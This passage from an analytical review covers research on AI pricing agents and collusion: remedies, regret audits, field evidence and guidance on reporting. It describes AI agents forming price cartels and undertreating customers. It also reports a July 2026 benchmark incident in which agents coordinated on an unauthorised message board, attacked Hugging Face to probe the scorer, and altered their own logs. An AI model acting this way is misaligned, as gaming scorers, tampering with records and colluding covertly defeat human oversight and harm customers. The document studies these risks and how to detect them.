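Mediation did best, apparently because it is free to use and prevents cheating in any trade that both agents hand to the mediator. Four of the seven rules did worse than no rule at all. Contracts made trading so cumbersome that agents completed 2,717 trades instead of 12,563, and they still broke 21% of the contracts that came due. Ng and Shen say paid punishment did poorly because agents left it to others to pay.

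The researchers ran each rule only once, so the ranking is uncertain. When they replaced the simple trolls with language-model saboteurs, the first version of the saboteur prompt raised honest agents' gains by 14%. The researchers suggest that the saboteurs acted as extra trading partners. Chance could also explain the increase, which is about as large as mediation's lead over rewiring. The most harmful of the six saboteur prompts reduced gains by 13%.

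A rule that protects honest traders can also protect a cartel. If sellers could let a mediator set their prices and prevent undercutting, they would no longer need to trust or punish each other. With such a mediator, the vending-machine agent that proposed a $2.15 price floor could not have broken its promise by charging $2.14. Rewiring shuts out cheats but would also give a biased group an easy way to shut out outsiders. Measuring only honest traders' gains would not reveal either danger.

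### Auditing a seller's regret

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose that a regulator require each seller to record data while its pricing algorithm is in use. The regulator would test those data for regret. This remedy doesn't depend on predicting how the software will behave.

Regret is the extra profit a seller could have earned by replacing its prices with better ones, given what its rivals charged. Hartline and colleagues use swap regret, introduced earlier. If both sellers in the two-seller market charge 1.925, each earns 0.337 per round. A seller that charged 1.662 instead would have earned 0.412, so its regret is 0.074 per round. If both charge the competitive price, regret is zero.

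The calculation holds the rival's prices fixed, so it ignores any retaliation. A seller therefore has regret whether it avoids undercutting for fear of a price war or because it has never discovered that undercutting is profitable. An auditor can detect both kinds of seller without finding out which is which.

To estimate regret, the auditor needs to know what the seller would have earned at other prices. Hartline and colleagues use the fact that many algorithms choose prices at random with known probabilities. Suppose a seller charged 1.925 with a probability of 95% and 1.662 with a probability of 5% over 1,000 rounds, while its rival stayed at 1.925. If the seller charged 1.662 in 50 of those rounds and earned 0.412 each time, its profit from them was 20.6. Dividing by 5% gives 412, the estimated profit from charging 1.662 in all 1,000 rounds, or 0.412 per round. If the seller had happened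 to charge 1.662 in 60 rounds instead, the estimate would have been 0.494 per round. The auditor therefore needs a long record to estimate profits reliably for rarely used prices.

A language model that names one price per round doesn't produce these probabilities, but Bichler and colleagues' cheaper interface outputs them as a list. Hartline and colleagues show that a seller can collect the necessary data by modifying any algorithm that already prices well, with little loss of performance. The original test required the seller to have some chance of choosing every allowed price. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) removes that requirement, so sellers can pass without trying prices they know to be bad.

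The regulator usually doesn't know a seller's true cost, so a seller passes if its prices were close to the best available for *some* plausible cost. A seller can therefore charge high prices and still pass, either by acting as though its costs were higher than they are or by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less.

The first loophole can be large. For a seller with a cost of 1.53, the most profitable response to a rival charging 1.925 is to charge 1.925 too. Two sellers with costs of 1 could therefore both charge 1.925, the full monopoly price, and show no regret unless the regulator could rule out a cost of 1.53. A regulator that knew costs were at most 1.20 would find a regret of at least 0.031 per round. In the experiments in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, a regulator that knew very little about a seller's cost could also fail to detect prices above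 the competitive level.

Hartline and colleagues accept these loopholes because courts can't know what sellers are thinking either. The test also has to cover every seller. In the earlier example where B charges $5 or $10 at random and A learns to charge $9, A has no regret and passes. B fails because it earns $2.50 per round on average and could have earned $8 by always charging $8 against A's actual prices.

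### From one model to another

Simulated tests of a remedy can miss the situations that matter. Hartline and colleagues make this objection to testing pricing software before its release, and point out that software can hide bad behaviour from its testers, as Volkswagen's did in emissions tests. Even without deception, a remedy can affect different agents differently.

Remedies that rely on wording have the weakest record. Garra's warning lowered prices with one prompt but not with the other. In *Institutional AI*, Grok-4 Fast scored lower with the written ban, while GPT-5 Mini scored higher. Each combination had 15 runs, and scores typically varied by about one point between runs. Chance could therefore explain much of both differences, and the ban may not have reliably changed any model's behaviour.

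Monitoring and fines worked more consistently, lowering the score by 0.86 to 1.73 points in all six combinations. But the researchers tested all six in the same market, and had chosen the size of the fines after pilot runs in it. When Ng and Shen adapted the system to their barter market, the gain over having no rule was only 7%.

Contracts did no better when the setting changed. Ng and Shen note that Tewolde and colleagues had found contracts to be among the most effective ways to sustain cooperation across six families of language models, but in much simpler games. They also cite an experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues in which agents could pay to punish those who didn't contribute to a common fund. Conventional language models contributed at rates of 69–94%, but reasoning models at 27–63%.

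A remedy that changes what agents earn or can do therefore seems more likely to carry over than one that only changes what they read, but a developer would still need to retest it for each new model, prompt and market. A regret audit doesn't rely on such a prediction, because it is based on each seller's own record in the market where that seller operates.

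## What the results show about deployed systems

Unlike a regret audit, a simulation uses a market the researcher built, so its results apply to deployed agents only if that market resembles the real one in relevant ways. How much has to match depends on the researcher's claim.

### Four kinds of claim

The easiest claim to support is that an outcome is possible. One well-documented run is enough, as long as the outcome doesn't come from a fault in the simulation, such as a formula that raises prices whatever the agents choose. Anthropic's short experiment supports this kind of claim because its Claude agents agreed on price floors.

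A researcher may also claim that one design makes an outcome more likely than another does. That claim requires repeated runs that differ in only one feature. The simulated prices don't have to be realistic, but the feature must have a similar effect in the real market, which is hard to guarantee. For example, Garra's warning about a regulator lowered prices with only one of two prompts, and changing the deployment interface can bring high prices down to competitive levels.

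A simulation alone can't show how often an outcome will occur in deployed systems, because the researcher chooses the conditions. Prices settled in 19 of Lee's 20 markets with four Claude sellers, but nobody knows how many real markets have four Claude sellers with similar instructions. To estimate how often the outcome occurs, researchers have to sample deployed systems, or at least find out how many real markets meet the simulation's conditions.

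To estimate the size of the harm, a researcher also needs to know what customers would have paid and bought without the agents. A formula gives the competitive price in a simulation, but nobody observes that price in a real market, where other data may also be incomplete. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, point out that there may be no single party who can see a whole economy of AI agents, because the agents belong to many users and organisations.

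Most experiments with AI agents support claims of the first two kinds. Field data can help show how often collusion, discrimination and exclusion occur and how much harm they cause, but other questions remain open.

### Petrol stations in Germany

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations there have to disclose their prices but not whether they use such software, so the team had to infer its use. Two of the team's members, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain how in a summary with the same main title.

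They tracked four aspects of each station's pricing: how many times a day it changed prices, how quickly it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to changes in the oil price and in the local weather. For each aspect, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. If at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as having adopted the software. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes happened in the summer of 2017.

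Stations might adopt software because their margins are already changing, so a simple comparison with other stations could mislead. The researchers instead predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted the software. A brand's headquarters may subsidise the software, which gives a station a reason to adopt it unrelated to its local market. The method works only if the brand didn't make other changes at the same time that affected margins.

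Adoption raised margins by roughly 15%, but only for stations with a local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. Assad's earlier working paper estimated smaller increases of 9% overall and 28% in two-station markets.

The software had no effect on margins at stations without competitors. If it raised margins elsewhere just by predicting demand better, those stations should have benefited too.

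A 40% higher margin raises the price by less than 40%. If a station earns 8 cents on a litre that sells for €1.40, the increase is 3.2 cents, or 2.3% of the price. In the simulated two-seller market, the competitive margin is 0.473, and raising it by 40% gives a price of about 1.66 and a price index of 0.42. Q-learners in that market reached an index of 0.67. The comparison is loose, because petrol stations face different demand and may not have been competing fully before they adopted pricing algorithms.

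The overall effect also depends on how many markets are affected. If each station had a 20% chance of adopting the software, independently of its neighbours, both stations would have it in only 4% of two-station markets. A 40% increase in margins in those markets would raise the average margin across all two-station markets by 1.6%. The true figure depends on how often neighbouring stations both adopt the software.

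The data don't show which software a station used, whether competitors bought the same product, or whether the software had learned to keep prices up. Once every station in a market had adopted pricing software, stations were more likely than before to cut their prices immediately after a competitor did, but no more likely to respond to a price rise. Q-learners punish rises too. Following cuts quickly could enforce collusion, but a seller interested only in current profit also follows a cut to some extent. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any of the firms involved, and they recommend a census of pricing software.

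### Online sellers, and people who can override the software

In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff studied online merchants who use automatic repricing tools. Merchants who started using such a tool lowered their prices by 16.9%, and market prices fell by 9.7%. One would expect both declines if the tools mostly undercut competitors.

Companies that sell repricing tools then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price to encourage competitors to raise theirs. If two sellers' tools have undercut each other down to $10 and one jumps to $15, the other can raise its price to $14.99 and still be cheaper. The undercutting then starts again. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, Musolff found that adopting such a strategy eventually raised market prices by 11.4%. If prices first fell by 9.7% and then rose by 11.4%, they would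 end up less than 1% above where they started, although the two estimates may not apply to the same products.

People designed these strategies, so the data can't show that learning algorithms discover collusion by themselves. The data do show that customers can face higher prices even when no algorithm has discovered collusion. According to Musolff's model, the average price over a cycle of resets and undercutting would be the monopoly price, and such cycles could become much more common. But they were still rare in the data, even among products with at least one merchant using a repricing tool. Musolff chose those products for convenience, so their rate of cycling isn't an estimate for online retail as a whole.

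Software can also raise prices without collusion or resets. Lee cites work by Brown and MacKay showing that when only some firms adopt faster pricing technology, prices can rise for all sellers. The findings on petrol stations fit this explanation less well, because margins rose only when every station in a small market had adopted the technology.

Simulations usually skip the decision to adopt an algorithm. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes a laboratory experiment in which people could hand their pricing to an algorithm capable of sustaining collusion. Many did, but the evidence that the algorithm made markets more collusive was limited. Participants repeatedly overrode it or undercut its prices, which discouraged others from adopting it. A simulation in which every seller uses such an algorithm from the first round would overstate the risk of collusion in a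 market like this.

### Agents and people under the same rules

Another way to check simulated agents is to compare them with people in the same role. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) compared GPT-5.1 agents with people who had taken part in a 2011 experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter. The market resembles car repair, where the seller knows what the customer needs but the customer doesn't.

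Four sellers and four customers trade for 16 rounds. In each round, a customer's problem is equally likely to be major or minor. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and fixes only minor problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and fixes both. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer. Sellers can cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a major problem (undertreatment) or by charging the higher price for the cheap treatment. The table covers markets in which customers couldn't recognise a seller from an earlier round.

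| Sellers | Customers per active seller | Average price | Undertreatment of major problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.54 | 5.35 | 73% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 3.03 | 4.66 | almost 100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | 3.19 | 3.95 | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 3.90 | 4.37 | 2% |

Prices were lower in the agents' markets than in the human ones, but trade was much more concentrated, with most customers going to one seller. People often undertreated customers, whereas the agents did so almost always or almost never, depending on one sentence in the prompt. An experiment with people would therefore have been a poor guide to how any of these agents behaved.

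The comparison is less reliable for the effects of rules. Erlei and Meub also tested a rule that sellers must charge for the treatment they actually provide. They measured efficiency on a scale from 0, where nobody gains more than they would by staying out of the market, to 1, where trade achieves the largest possible gain. The rule raised efficiency from 0.13 to 0.34 among people but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.09 among agents with no stated goal.

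An uneven mix of problems may explain the drop. These agents nearly always gave the cheap treatment, and the published payoffs imply that it worked in about 63% of trades without the rule and 40% with it. With an even mix, both figures would have been close to 50%, and efficiency would have been about 0.25 without the rule and 0.31 with it, a slight improvement. The human scores also use a different scale, because human sellers could earn 1.6 per round by not trading and the agents couldn't.

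Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, ran a simpler comparison. Each day, commuters choose between two roads, and a road's travel time is 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of commuters on it. If they split evenly, every trip takes 60 minutes.

Fifty GPT-5.4 mini agents averaged 64 minutes when a daily tip named the road that had been less crowded the day before. When the tip came with a warning that many others would see it and switch, about 96% of agents crowded onto the other road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved about 69 minutes by switching alone, so this wasn't a Nash equilibrium, yet the crowding lasted all 100 rounds.

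Groups of 20 people given the same warning stayed close to an even split. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and five people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44. In a real city, each delayed agent might also be travelling on behalf of a person. Agents based on Claude Haiku and Gemini reacted in the same direction but didn't get stuck on one road, and neither did the GPT model when it could reason first.

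### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had mistakenly been given an impossible task.

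The review game described earlier has a similar incentive, because agents that follow its rule lose most of the reward. In Cahyono's version of that game, newcomers also picked up a violation from partners who were already committing it. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that some agents in the July incident justified taking part by pointing out that their peers were doing it.

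The earlier simulations lacked other features too. Their researchers supplied the private channels, while OpenAI's agents found one themselves. Nakamura and colleagues' coalitions had two members, and Willis and colleagues' much larger groups couldn't talk. The July agents also divided up the work, and one coordinator issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents joined experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the rest, which an agent that considers only its own score would have little reason to do.

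The group also held together without the punishment a cartel needs. Its members shared a goal, finding a general way to fool the scorer, and one agent's success didn't reduce another's. A test that looks only for retaliation against defectors would therefore have missed this kind of coordination.

The incident proves that large-scale unauthorised coordination can happen outside a simulation designed to provoke it, but we can't infer from it how common such coordination is. The agents influenced one another, so this was one event rather than 1,200 independent ones. OpenAI had also switched off monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks, as Anderson notes, so the conditions differed from those of an ordinary product.

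### What could make a simulated result misleading

Simulated markets are usually small and simple. Lee notes that research on algorithmic collusion deals almost entirely with identical sellers, and mostly with just two. Small markets can be realistic, since the largest effect among petrol stations came from markets with two or three stations. Assumptions about customers may be a bigger problem. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) includes sponsored advertising and the effort customers spend searching, and finds that algorithms may then lower prices. Sellers that hold down their bids for advertisements have lower costs and may pass on some of the savings.

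The training data of language models may also include descriptions of these experiments. The two-seller market has been a standard test since 2020, so the data could contain its competitive and monopoly prices. The currency test used by Tran and Yu would detect a model that repeats a memorized price, but not one that learned from its training data that rivals earn more by avoiding price wars.

Like the data-leakage objection to experiments on conventions, this objection casts more doubt on whether agents discovered the behaviour themselves than on whether they would behave that way in use. Deployed models are trained on the same books, so they could draw on the same knowledge. The results would still be misleading if the models applied that knowledge only in markets that resemble textbook examples.

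Agents may behave differently when they recognise a test. Erlei and Meub prompted their agents to pretend to be participants in an experiment and not to break character. This could bias the results in either direction, since an agent might hide misconduct because it thinks it is being tested, or form a cartel more readily because no real people would be harmed. Researchers can measure part of the effect by running the same market with and without mentioning an experiment, although a model may recognise an artificial market anyway.

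The agents in the July incident went further and tried to alter the records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they reached their answers. METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Researchers who rely on an agent's log should therefore store it where the agent can't change it.

Companies also replace their models within months, and small changes in training can greatly change how a model behaves. Anderson reports that Anthropic traced the cartels and lies in Vending-Bench Arena to two kinds of training, one for business tasks and one meant to help the model resist hostile agents. When Anthropic left both out of Claude Opus 4.8's training, the behaviour disappeared, though later Claude models again proposed price floors. A result therefore applies to the version tested, and one improved version doesn't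 prove a trend.

Finally, many studies use a language model to decide which conduct counts as collusion. Even a fairly accurate judge can badly overstate a rare problem. Suppose it flags 90% of runs with collusion and 10% of runs without it, and 50 of 1,000 runs involve collusion. It will flag 45 of those and 95 innocent ones. The apparent rate is 14% instead of 5%, and about two-thirds of the accusations are wrong. A researcher who knows the error rates can correct the total:

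true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate) = (14% − 10%) / (90% − 10%) = 5%

The correction fixes the overall rate but doesn't show which accusations are wrong, and it requires people to check a sample of the judge's decisions. The July investigators' transcripts were so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. One classifier was so poor at separating attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs that METR combined the two categories.

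### When agents never try the harmful strategy

Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing algorithms in simulated scenarios and flag those that punish price cuts. If an algorithm punishes a cut in a test, the authority knows it can do so, but a test without punishment is much weaker evidence that it can't.

The weakness is partly statistical. If 100 independent runs produce no collusion, the true rate could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 20 runs, it could be as high as 14%.

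More runs don't solve the problem if agents hardly ever try the harmful strategy during the test. For example, the small model that Tran and Yu trained against a cheating rival started price wars only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities. At those rates, a test with 1,000 opportunities would have a 56% to 88% chance of containing no price wars, while a million real decisions would contain about 125 to 575 of them. An agent that kept learning could discover from those few attempts that the strategy is profitable.

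The model started price wars once the researchers had forced some into its training, so it had lacked experience rather than the ability to learn. A stronger test would make an agent try the harmful strategy, let it see the profit, and then check whether it continues. Reading the agents' plans can't replace this test, because most of Tran and Yu's agents that wrote about price wars never started one.

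A test's design can also guarantee that it finds no explicit agreement between sellers. If the sellers can't send messages, the result doesn't show whether they would make an agreement if they could. Deployed agents may have channels that their developers don't know about, as the July incident showed.

### What a credible report should disclose

A report should first state which of the four claims it makes. "Language models collude" could mean that one pair did so once or that most deployed pairs will. Readers also need enough detail to judge whether the evidence fits the claim:

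- **The market.** The report should give the payoffs, the permitted actions and the competitive and monopoly benchmarks for the number of sellers tested. It should also list what the agents could not do, such as send messages or leave the market.
- **The agents.** This covers the exact model versions and reasoning settings, the full prompts, the records the agents saw, and whether anything told them that they were in a test. Ezaki and colleagues recommend treating any message sent to the agents as an intervention, since a single sentence raised their agents' average travel time by half an hour.
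- **The runs.** Researchers should report every run, including failed and discarded ones, and the spread of results as well as the average. A market with 50 interacting agents counts as one observation, not 50.
- **The test for collusion.** The report should include the responses to forced price cuts as well as an index of prices or profits. It should also show how often the test detects agents that researchers have told to collude, and how often it accuses agents that can't.
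- **The judge.** If a language model labels the conduct, the report needs its instructions and its error rates on cases that people have checked.
- **The losers.** A group average can hide who pays, as it did when agents and people shared the roads. The report should give separate results for sellers, customers and anyone shut out.

A report on a real incident needs further information. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants investigators to answer, including which models took part, under what conditions, which safeguards were active and whether different instances colluded. METR also wants them to try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause.

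A report should tell readers what access the investigators had and who could edit their findings. METR discloses that it accepted no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free computing credits, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information. METR also states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.
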